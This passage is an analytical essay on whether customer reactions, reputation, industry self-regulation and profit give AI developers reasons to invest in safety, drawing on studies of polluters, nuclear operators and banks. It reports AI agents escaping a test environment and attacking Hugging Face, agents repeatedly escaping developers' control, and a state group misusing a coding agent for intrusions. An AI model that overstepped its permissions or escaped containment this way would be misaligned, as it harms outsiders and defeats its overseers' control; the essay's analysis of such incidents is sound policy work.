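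One weakness is that the harm to outsiders was mild compared with a catastrophe. Half of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions, and customers who ignored those might still react to deaths. Another is the small sample, which leaves the estimate for outsiders compatible with a true reputational loss of nearly 2 percent of the firm's value. The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger than the evidence that harming outsiders causes no reputational loss.

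The VoxEU column *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, which summarizes the research, concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties when firms harm outsiders, because reputational damage adds nothing to the fine in those cases.

### What polluters lose

Environmental violations are more like AI accidents, since pollution can injure or kill outsiders. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) covers 283 cases reported in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1980 and 1991.

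Relative to the expected return, the firm's shares fell 1.58 percent over two days when the first report was an allegation and 1.92 percent when it was a formal charge or lawsuit. There was no clear change when the first report was a settlement, probably because investors already knew about the case.

Legal costs can explain these falls without any damage to the polluters' reputations. In the cases that began with an allegation or charge and for which Lott and colleagues knew the eventual legal penalty, the penalty averaged 1.70 percent of the firm's value, while the shares had fallen by 1.55 percent. The legal figure omits lawyers' fees and the profits the firm gave up by stopping the illegal activity, and including them would strengthen the result.

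*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) later reached the same conclusion. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the article covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with penalty data for 148 of them. In those cases, legal penalties averaged 2.26 percent of the firm's value, and share value fell by an average of 0.62 percent. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the shareholders' loss, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

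| Who was harmed | Abnormal change in share value | Legal cost as a share of firm value | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (Armour and colleagues) | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Outsiders, financial misconduct (Armour and colleagues) | +0.24%, not distinguishable from zero | 0.19% | None detected |
| Mainly outsiders, pollution 1980–91 (Lott and colleagues) | −1.55% | 1.70% | None detected |
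| Mainly outsiders, pollution 1980–2000 (Karpoff and colleagues) | −0.62% | 2.26% | None detected |

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original period and on more recent data, and confirmed the earlier findings. In the recent data, share prices fell less after a violation, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' value, so the one force that did discipline polluters had weakened. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

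All of these are averages over mostly ordinary violations. In one comparison, Lott and colleagues set aside five cases with extreme actual or potential penalties, including the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Excluding these cases is sensible for studying a typical violation, but it removes the case most like a catastrophe. They also acknowledge that reputational penalties might be small because the typical violation did little harm. Like the British study, their comparison is too imprecise to rule out a reputational loss of between 1 and 2 percent of a firm's value.

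### Partners protect themselves

The economist Jonathan Karpoff, who worked on several of these studies, surveyed the field in 2012 in *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* His explanation is that people who do business with a firm change their terms when they expect to be hurt themselves. A customer who was overcharged will look for another supplier, and an investor misled by false accounts will want a higher return. Neither has the same reason to act when the firm pollutes someone else's drinking water.

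Studies of fraud support this explanation. Karpoff and Lott (1993) found that lost reputation made up more than 90 percent of what firms lost by defrauding the people they did business with. When a firm is found to have published misleading accounts, part of the fall in its share price is a correction, because the false figures had inflated the price. After removing that part and the legal penalties, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, attributed two thirds of the loss to reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Since the method can detect a reputational penalty for fraud, its failure to find one for pollution is more informative.

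Self-interest can still make customers react to harm done to others. Lott and colleagues describe an argument that customers may doubt the quality of a firm's products if it is caught dumping waste or falsifying documents. Similarly, a bank might leave an AI developer that let criminals steal a dangerous model, because the bank fears for its own data. This would give the developer a reason to improve security. But the strength of that reason would depend on how closely the danger to strangers is tied to the danger to the bank, and some precautions against catastrophe do nothing to protect customers' data.

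### Customers who did react

Some customers do punish a firm for harming others. The best evidence comes from BP's petrol stations after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and oil from BP's well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for months. BP's petrol was no worse than before, and drivers could buy the same product nearby. In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020) found that BP stations sold about 4 percent less fuel in the month after the spill and that their margins fell by about 3 cents a gallon.

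Invented round numbers can show the scale. A station that sells 100,000 gallons a month at a margin of 20 cents earns $20,000. If it sells 4 percent less at a margin of 17 cents, it earns $16,320. Across 10,000 such stations, the loss is about $37 million a month, or $440 million over a year. BP eventually put the cost of the spill at more than $60 billion, most of it for clean-up, settlements and penalties. On these numbers, the loss from even a year-long boycott would have been less than 1 percent of the cost of the spill. Many of the stations belonged to independent owners who had nothing to do with drilling, so part of the loss would have fallen on them.

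BP's "Beyond Petroleum" advertising campaign had presented the company as environmentally responsible in the years before the spill. The study also found that prices held up better where BP had advertised more. If a firm can protect its reputation with advertising, it has less reason to make its wells safer.

Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues found something similar in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, which classified 21,932 company press releases. After major violations of environmental, labour or consumer safety law, firms took more steps to improve their reputations, but these steps typically did nothing for the people the firms had harmed. This suggests that managers do worry about their reputation after harming outsiders, but their concern can lead to spending that has no effect on the danger.

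Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell on news of companies harming the environment and rose on news of initiatives to protect it, and argues that society's expectations affect how much such behaviour matters to a firm. The falls are evidence of lost customers only if they exceed the expected legal costs. Karpoff and colleagues also found falls, but fines and clean-up bills were enough to explain them.

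If polluters feared bad publicity itself, a public reprimand should make them more careful even without a fine. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution in the United States and found that fines improved compliance with the law, but they detected no effect from sanctions that cost no money.

So a firm can lose business when its customers care about harm to others, and an AI developer might face a stronger reaction than a typical polluter. Deaths attract more attention than a late report, and a few large customers with strong principles could matter more than thousands of drivers. Estimating the strength of that reaction requires evidence about *d*, the share of customers who leave, from cases in which someone other than the customers was hurt.

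### When one firm's disaster hurts its rivals

The studies so far compare a guilty firm with the rest of the market, so they can miss a loss that falls on a whole industry, such as when one accident convinces people that the technology itself is dangerous. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage every AI developer's reputation, creating a collective action problem. Each developer would gain from the others' precautions but would rather leave the expense to them.

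Market concentration clearly helps in this case. Suppose a disaster at any one developer would cut the whole industry's value by $400 billion, with each firm losing in proportion to its market share. A precaution at one firm that lowers the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000 is then worth $400 million to the industry. A monopolist would spend up to that amount on it, but one of four equal firms would spend at most $100 million, and one of twenty at most $20 million.

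Suppose a firm with market share *m* would bear a fraction *m* of the industry's loss, and its chance of starting the disaster is also proportional to *m*. Then the firm responsible bears, on average, a fraction of the loss equal to the sum of squared market shares, which is the usual measure of concentration. This fraction is 0.25 for four equal firms and 0.05 for twenty.

This calculation counts only the industry's loss. If the same disaster also cost outsiders $10 trillion that no court made the industry pay, a monopolist would bear $400 billion of the $10.4 trillion total, or about 4 percent. Each of four equal firms would bear about 1 percent. Merging the four would quadruple the incentive to prevent the disaster but still leave out about 96 percent of the harm. A firm's share of the loss from a rival's disaster may also be smaller than it appears, because the firm can gain some of the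 rival's customers.

An industry can try to solve the problem without merging. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees's history of the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Each company's future depended on its least careful competitor, because another accident could have closed every reactor in the country.

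The institute sent teams that included experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, and it graded what they found. Chief executives learned how they compared with their peers. In 1987, the government regulator ordered the shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to deal with management's failings, and the company's leadership changed soon afterwards.

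Rees gives much of the credit to this peer pressure, but he also stresses that the institute could turn to a government regulator when a company resisted. Because every operator of a nuclear plant joined, nobody can compare members with non-members, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. Unlike AI developers, most of the companies were also regional monopolies whose prices a public commission set, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers and could often recover the cost of safety through their rates. In Cartwright and Hardie's terms, these were support factors, and an AI developer that shared details of a dangerous flaw with its rivals would lack them.

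The chemical industry tried something similar with fewer of these advantages. After Bhopal, its US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and accidents. Many chemical firms did not join, so researchers could compare members with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found no evidence that joining made firms improve faster. If anything, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had no outside inspections at the time and no effective way to punish members who ignored the codes.

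Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013 and covering 1988 to 2001, had more mixed results. In one, they estimated that joining raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the other, they estimated that joining lowered the likelihood of accidents by about 70 percent. Both estimates depend on statistical adjustments for the fact that firms chose whether to join.

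The difference may arise because an explosion injures the firm's own workers, stops production and makes the news, while a small increase in toxic gas in the air does none of these things. If so, the programme worked where firms already stood to lose from the harm they caused. Like an explosion, an AI catastrophe would be impossible to ignore, but the everyday conduct that makes a catastrophe more likely may be as hard for outsiders to notice as the gas.

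### When the first catastrophe may be the last

Reputation gives a firm a reason to prevent failures because customers can stop buying from it afterward. If the first serious failure kills most of the customers or ends the market for AI, there are no future sales to lose. The firm's owners would still want to avoid such a failure because they would suffer too, but customers' reactions would give them no further reason to.

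Reputation would be a weaker deterrent even for a smaller catastrophe, because a reputational penalty can't exceed what the firm is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion would lose every customer after an accident that killed 10,000 people, its reputation gives it no more reason to prevent an accident that would kill 10 million.

That leaves customers' reaction to lesser failures and warnings. They might leave a developer whose model nearly helped someone make a pathogen, just as Rose suggested that passengers might leave an airline they caught cutting corners. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, which raises *f*, the chance that carelessness comes to light. In the earlier example, if skipping a precaution led to a known near miss in 1 year out of 10 and every customer then left, a premium of $4 would be enough. If only 1 in 20 customers left, the premium would have to be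 $80.

The threat of losing customers can also lead a developer to hide a near miss, because the developer may know about it before anyone else does. The more its reputation is worth, the more it gains by keeping quiet. The nuclear institute's private meetings let companies discuss such events without making them public, but customers can't react to events they don't know about. The most useful evidence for AI would therefore come from failures that became public and endangered people other than the customers, while those customers could still switch to another company.

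## Check whether the safety customers buy also protects outsiders

A driver who buys a car with better brakes to protect herself also makes pedestrians safer. Businesses that choose safer AI to protect themselves may protect strangers in the same way. This is the best reply to the objection that customers rarely punish a firm for endangering other people, because it holds even if customers don't care about anyone else.

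Many businesses now buy *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or the company's own software. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants it to follow instructions, stay within its permissions and ignore commands that an attacker hides in an email. An agent that keeps to its permissions in a customer's network should also be less likely to break into someone else's. If developers compete to sell such agents, the part of the English hospital result that could carry over is that rivals improve quality when buyers can see it and switch.

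The reply only covers safety work that, like brakes, customers want and that also protects outsiders. A device that kept the car below the speed limit would also protect pedestrians, but many drivers would pay to have it removed. And few drivers know whether the factory that built their car stores its solvents safely, so few can choose a car on that basis.

### Shared, unwelcome and unseen safety work

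AI developers do all three kinds of work.

| Kind of safety work | Examples | Effect on revenue | Likely effect of more competition for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared:** customers want it and it protects outsiders | Reliability; agents that stay within their permissions | Raises it | More of it, if customers can judge it and switch |
| **Unwelcome:** it protects outsiders at customers' expense | Refusing requests; delaying a release; withholding dangerous knowledge | Lowers it | Less of it, because a refused customer can go to a rival |
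| **Unseen:** it protects outsiders and customers can't observe it | Securing and monitoring models during training and internal use | None directly | None directly, though it may lose staff and money to work that sells |

In the earlier algebra, a developer spent a single sum, *s*, on safety. If it instead decides separately how much to spend on each of the three kinds of safety work, the same stopping rule applies to each. All three lower *p*, the chance of a catastrophe, but *R*′(*s*) is positive for shared work, negative for unwelcome work and zero for unseen work.

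Suppose a filter that stops a model from answering questions about dangerous viruses costs its developer $2 million a year to run. It also blocks some legitimate biologists, who take $30 million of business a year to a rival. The filter lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would cost the developer $500 billion and outsiders $10 trillion, the filter is worth $5 million a year to the developer and $100 million a year to outsiders. The developer would therefore lose $27 million a year by using it. Without a rival, most of the biologists might stay. If lost sales fell to $1 million a year, the developer would gain $2 million a year by using the filter.

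Competition can therefore improve the safety customers want while making a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a developer has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year: 3 from agents that exceed their permissions while working for customers, 4 from people who misuse its models, and 3 from models in training or internal use. If competition halves the risk from customers' agents, the total falls to 8.5 in 10,000. If competition also leads the developer to refuse fewer requests, and the risk from misuse rises by half, the total becomes 10.5 in 10,000. We can't use a hospital study to estimate the risk from misuse, because hardly any patients want to use their treatment to hurt someone else.

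### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Developers have a lot of money at stake in shared safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses provided more than half of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). These customers have good reason to worry about agents that exceed their instructions.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, told investors about this danger when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned that its models might act against a user's intent, for example by gaining access to other parties' systems. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also acknowledged that its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks.

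These warnings don't show that any customer has left, because companies routinely list many risks before selling shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. But investors read a prospectus to learn what the firm could lose, *L*, so the length of its risk section is not evidence of the size of *H*, the uncompensated harm to outsiders.

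An agent that follows instructions reliably protects outsiders only if its user means no harm. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets around the world. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers were the users, so a model that followed its user's instructions more reliably could have made the attacks worse. The targets needed a model that refused, or a developer that checked who was using it. Anthropic concedes that its identity checks vary with how customers access its models, and that people may get around its safeguards.

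A developer can sometimes recover part of the cost of an unwelcome precaution. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions that OpenAI opened its GPT-6 Cyber model to customers in a programme called Daybreak Red after the model found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. Selling a dangerous capability to a limited group brings in more money than withholding it, but it also gives the developer a commercial reason to enlarge the group.

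Evidence about safety work that customers can't see comes mostly from insiders. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, describes years of warnings from OpenAI's staff about internal security, some of which reached the board. Too many employees could read technical documents unrelated to their work, and researchers often changed internal testing tools without rigorously reviewing the security of each change. OpenAI responds that it protects its most sensitive projects with separate, restricted systems. Whether the staff or OpenAI is right, a company comparing two AI subscriptions could not have known about any of this.

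### When customers pay for safety

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, analyses shared safety formally. In one example, competing travel agencies use the same provider's model in their chatbots. An agency loses money or reputation if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to do more safety training of its own, and competes for travellers.

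Where the agencies do some of the training themselves, each one aims for a level of safety equal to

(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here *b* is the cost of accidents that training can reduce, λ is the price of a unit of training, β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases, and *A* measures how much profit an agency loses when its costs rise. If one agency's costs rise, its rivals pick up some of its business. The agency counts that as a loss, but for the industry as a whole it is only a transfer, so the level that maximizes the industry's joint profit comes from a smaller *A*. The agency's *A* is larger by a factor of

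(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0, when their services have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. If β = 1, each agency aims for √2.3, or about 1.5 times, the level of safety that would maximize the industry's profit.

Here, competition among customer-facing firms raises safety compared with the same firms acting together, not compared with a market of fewer firms. In the same example, each agency aims for about 17 percent less safety when there are five agencies than when there are two, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. The provider's own training increases with the number of agencies, because every agency benefits from it and the provider can collect fees from more of them. Total safety may therefore fall and then rise as the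 number of agencies grows.

The provider may still invest too little because it has to share the gains. Suppose another $1 million of training would save each of five agencies $300,000, for a total of $1.5 million. If the provider can collect only half of that in higher fees, it gets $750,000 and doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates alone.

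An appendix to the paper briefly considers several competing providers. It assumes that agencies find it hard to switch, and concludes that competition would lower the providers' fees without changing anyone's investment in safety. The model therefore gives no reason to expect more safety from having either more or fewer AI developers. The appendix also finds that if a regulator moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider passes it back through its fees and safety stays the same.

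The paper covers lower-impact errors, such as offensive language and unqualified advice, whose frequency falls predictably as developers add training data. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Even its broadest measure of welfare adds only harm to consumers, so it omits *H*. We can use the paper to predict how much customers will spend on shared safety, but we would need separate evidence that this spending makes a catastrophe less likely.

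### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the attack harmed an outsider, although the harm was far short of a catastrophe.

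The incident casts some doubt on the idea that customers' demands protect everyone. Inc. Russia reports that the experimental model had been given a nearly impossible task and kept going. In its report, OpenAI attributes the attack to an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's persistence and the way several agents interacted. Customers presumably like persistence, since an agent that gives up easily is of little use for long tasks. They may also want the agent to respect limits, but a developer can deliver a persistent agent that doesn't.

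The models were also still experimental, so the failure occurred in work that customers don't see. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, because it concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. After the incident, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that the company later pulled the planned launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

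OpenAI has made some of this work easier to see. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes its safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside research groups examine its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage their overseers' work. But it will examine only models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. If customers read and trust the findings of such inspections, they could start paying for safety work they can't observe themselves.

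These steps cost money and time, so something must have pushed OpenAI to take them. Market pressure may not be the explanation, since a customer worried about agents would probably ask for better controls in the product, not a halt to the training of a model it had never used. Pressure from outsiders may not explain the pause either. California's attorney general alleges that the agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, which would have given the company its own reason to stop them.

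The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. It looks like safety that customers don't want, because it delays a finished model they might buy. But a model that does things its users never intended may also be a bad product, and withholding it would then protect the developer's sales.

### Did customers leave?

OpenAI's annualized revenue for September 2026 was nearly $50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters report. (Annualized revenue usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12.) Early press reports had wrongly put the September figure at nearly $70 billion, up from about $40 billion in August. Growth that large would have hidden any reaction from customers.

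Accounts of the mistake differ. Business Today says investors added the 70 percent growth that OpenAI had told them about to the $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. Reuters' source says the mistake came from an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's, which include sales through cloud companies that OpenAI leaves out. Anyone who cited the $70 billion as evidence that customers ignore harm to outsiders should replace that figure.

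The corrected record still shows rapid growth. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, which began in the month of the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the increase to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the number of people paying for ChatGPT rose slightly, to about 100 million.

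That rules out a mass departure but not a reaction of ordinary size. If the attack cost OpenAI 4 percent of its third-quarter sales, about the share that BP's petrol stations lost after the Deepwater Horizon spill, revenue would otherwise have been about $10.4 billion and grown by 55 percent instead of 49. Nobody can tell whether that happened without knowing how much the new models and lower prices would have brought in on their own. Business customers with long contracts may also have been unable to leave yet.

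Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the same quarter, so customers did not visibly move from one to the other. But Anthropic had its own troubles, including disappointment with several of its models and concerns about how it retained data, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. And if OpenAI's spokesman is right that every major AI lab has found the same problem in its models, Anthropic has had such incidents too.

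Growth then stopped. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. People familiar with the matter attributed much of this to the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2.

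The stall could mean that customers finally lost trust. It could equally be a result of caution, if pulling GPT-6.1 Astra left OpenAI without a strong new model to sell. Both explanations fit the dates, and the reporting contains no direct evidence for either.

Customers may also not have known enough to react. California's attorney general claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. His office says the company notified dozens of organizations about intrusions, most of which had not become public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company did disclose six more incidents in September. Still, if most incidents stayed private, the chance that customers hear about a failure (*f*) was low, and we can learn little from steady sales about how customers would respond if they knew about every incident.

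A better test would compare the renewal rate for business contracts that happened to be due to expire just before the news of the attack with the rate for those due to expire just after. If the rate was lower afterward, and the drop was larger among customers using agents, that would suggest those customers feared for their own systems. A similar drop among customers without agents would be better evidence that they objected to the harm itself. OpenAI has the records needed for this test, but outsiders don't.

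### Staff, governments and owners

OpenAI's employees had complained about internal security long before the attack. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the company moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. The timing suggests that the attack prompted this move after years of warnings had failed to. But the warnings may have sped up the response by showing managers where the weaknesses were. Many of the warnings were also about leaks of confidential information rather than runaway agents.

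California's formal investigation can't have caused the August move, because Attorney General Rob Bonta didn't open it until September, but OpenAI may have expected an investigation. Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI published its account of its safeguards two days after the suit, which looks like a reply, but putting monitoring in place across its internal systems would take longer than that.

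Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profit organizations also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, days before Bonta's suit, to stop further AI development. Lawsuits by outsiders could make developers more careful even if no customers left. Researchers who studied only customers' behaviour would not see that effect, and those who tracked only how careful developers became might wrongly attribute it to customers.

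The evidence from OpenAI's owners is mixed. According to Business Today, chief executive Sam Altman argued in September that safety concerns made it a bad time to sell shares to the public. He may have wanted freedom to put safety before quarterly results, or he may have expected new shareholders to pay less while the incidents were in the news. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, up from $852 billion earlier in the year. They had recently forced it to lower its target, but the worry they expressed was about its finances.

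Those valuations can't show what the attack cost. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a public exchange, so economists can't compare their price just before and after the news, as they did for polluters and banks. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so if one of its models harms an outsider, researchers can use its share price to see what investors think the incident will cost the company. They will still have to separate the cost of losing customers from the costs of lawsuits and new regulation.

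## Work out what higher profits give a firm to lose

A disaster that bankrupts a firm destroys its future profits even if no customer reacts, so a firm that expects more profit has more to lose. Profit also gives a firm money for testing, maintenance and staff. Either the incentive or the money could make profitable firms safer, and Rose could not separate the two effects in the airline data.

The difference matters for AI because expected profits raise *L*, the firm's own loss from a catastrophe. Spare money doesn't change *L* and only lets the firm pay for safety that somebody there already wants. Economists have studied the fear of losing future profits mostly in banks.

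### Why a profitable bank avoids gambles

A bank needs a licence, called a charter, and loses it if it can't repay its depositors. Its *charter value* is the future profit it would lose along with its charter. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that a bank with a valuable charter may do best by being extremely cautious. Marcus noted that economists had ignored the charter when they assumed that a bank does best by taking big risks at the deposit insurer's expense.

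Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), turned the idea into a simple test. In each period a bank chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return overall, but the owners keep the winnings and leave most of the losses to the deposit insurer. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent as long as

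extra expected profit from gambling now ≤ chance that the gamble fails × present value of later profits.

Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year from prudent lending and values each year's profit at 10 percent less than the previous year's. Its profits after this year are then worth $90 million today. A gamble would add $10 million to this year's expected profit but has a 20 percent chance of ruining the bank. The expected loss of later profits is $18 million, so the bank refuses. If competition cuts the prudent profit to $3 million a year, the later profits are worth only $27 million. The expected loss falls to $5.4 million, and the bank gambles because the expected gain is still $10 million.

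In the model, a bank is careful only to protect its own future profits. The government insures depositors, so they choose a bank by its interest rate alone. The bank also ignores the insurer's losses, so it would be just as willing to take a gamble that would cost taxpayers ten times as much. An AI developer is in the same situation if its customers are indifferent to catastrophe and its victims are strangers, and it too could be careful in order to protect its future profits.

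Hellmann and colleagues find that limiting entry is not an ideal way to make banks more cautious, even though having fewer banks would raise profits and so encourage caution. A bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more on each extra deposit, so it has a reason to outbid its rivals for deposits, and it can still do so when it has few rivals. Hellmann and colleagues prefer capping deposit rates and requiring owners to put in a minimum amount of their own capital.

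In the 1960s and 1970s, a ceiling on deposit interest rates raised American banks' profits, but the banks spent part of the gain on attracting depositors with new branches, advertising and gifts such as toasters. AI developers with few rivals might likewise spend their extra profits on outdoing one another, and then each would have less to lose than its market share suggests.

### What Keeley found

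American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition was to blame. He hypothesized that competition reduced charter values, and that banks with less to lose then chose riskier assets and held less capital. The 1988 working paper of the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

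Nobody can observe a bank's future profits, so Keeley inferred them from its share price. He added the market value of the bank's shares to the book value of its debts and divided the total by the book value of its assets. For example, a bank with $100 billion of assets, $95 billion of debts and shares worth $8 billion has a ratio of 1.03. Investors value the shares at $3 billion more than their book value of $5 billion, and Keeley's method treats that $3 billion as charter value.

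*Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) reports Keeley's finding that the average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. The ratio tended to fall when a state made it easier for banks to expand within its borders, which supports the idea that competition caused the decline. Easing the rules on banks from other states had no statistically significant effect. Banks with higher ratios also held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors considered them safer.

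Well-run banks may be both safer and more valuable, so this pattern doesn't prove that charter value caused the caution. Investors can also value banks too highly. Furlong and Kwan report that almost every publicly traded bank holding company in their sample had a positive charter value at the end of 2003. Less than five years later, several of the largest American banks needed a government rescue. Furlong and Kwan attribute much of the rise in the ratios since 1990 to a good economy and better efficiency, so a high ratio isn't evidence of a concentrated market.

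### When higher prices make borrowers reckless

*Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003) argued that this theory had made regulators and central bankers less supportive of competition and had led them to encourage mergers when banks were unstable. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) called the evidence "mixed" and described a mechanism that works in the opposite direction.

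A bank's borrowers also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a shopkeeper borrows $100,000. Before interest, a safe plan would earn him $12,000. A risky plan would earn $20,000 half the time and otherwise fail, leaving him with nothing and the bank with a loss. If the loan costs $3,000 in interest, he keeps $9,000 with the safe plan and an average of $8,500 with the risky one, so he chooses the safe plan. If it costs $6,000, he keeps $6,000 with the safe plan and an average of $7,000 with the risky one, so he chooses the risky plan. A bank with few rivals can charge more for loans, and its borrowers may then take risks that cause the bank to fail.

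*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) adds a factor that this argument leaves out. Lower interest rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce the interest a bank collects from borrowers who repay, which covers its losses on those who don't. In the paper's benchmark, a loan's chance of default is 1 percent plus half the interest rate, and a bank loses 45 cents of each dollar that defaults. Applying the paper's formula to four interest rates gives the following results.

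| Interest rate on loans | Average share of loans that default | Largest share the bank can survive | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 53% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 11% | 31% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3% | 12.5% |

As the number of banks grows and competition pushes rates down, a bank's chance of failure first falls and then rises. In the benchmark, it is lowest with three banks. That number should not be used in an argument about AI, because Martinez-Miera and Repullo chose the model's values to illustrate possible shapes of this curve, not to be realistic. If borrowers ignore the interest rate, a monopoly is safest. If they respond twice as strongly as in the benchmark, the safest number of banks is about ten, and if nearly all loans succeed or fail together, it can exceed a hundred. Adding charter value to the model made banks safer but did not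 change the safest number.

### Evidence on both sides

In *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006) suggest that earlier results were mixed partly because most studies measured either risk or competition well, but not both. The IMF version of their study used about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, the opposite of what charter value alone would predict. But markets differ in many ways besides concentration, and a troubled banking system may become concentrated because weak banks disappear.

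*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) avoids that problem by studying national banks in nineteenth-century America. Founding a bank required at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, and twice as much in a somewhat larger one. When a census showed that a town had grown past 6,000, new banks there had to meet the higher requirement, but existing banks did not. The paper compares towns on either side of that threshold and finds that banks lent more where entry was easier, but also took more risk and were more likely to fail.

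This is better evidence that competition itself causes risk, because bankers couldn't choose whether a town's population was above or below 6,000. The United States had no federal deposit insurance at the time, so the result doesn't depend on it. But these were mostly small-town lenders, and the design doesn't separate the effect of charter value from other effects of easier entry, such as faster growth in lending.

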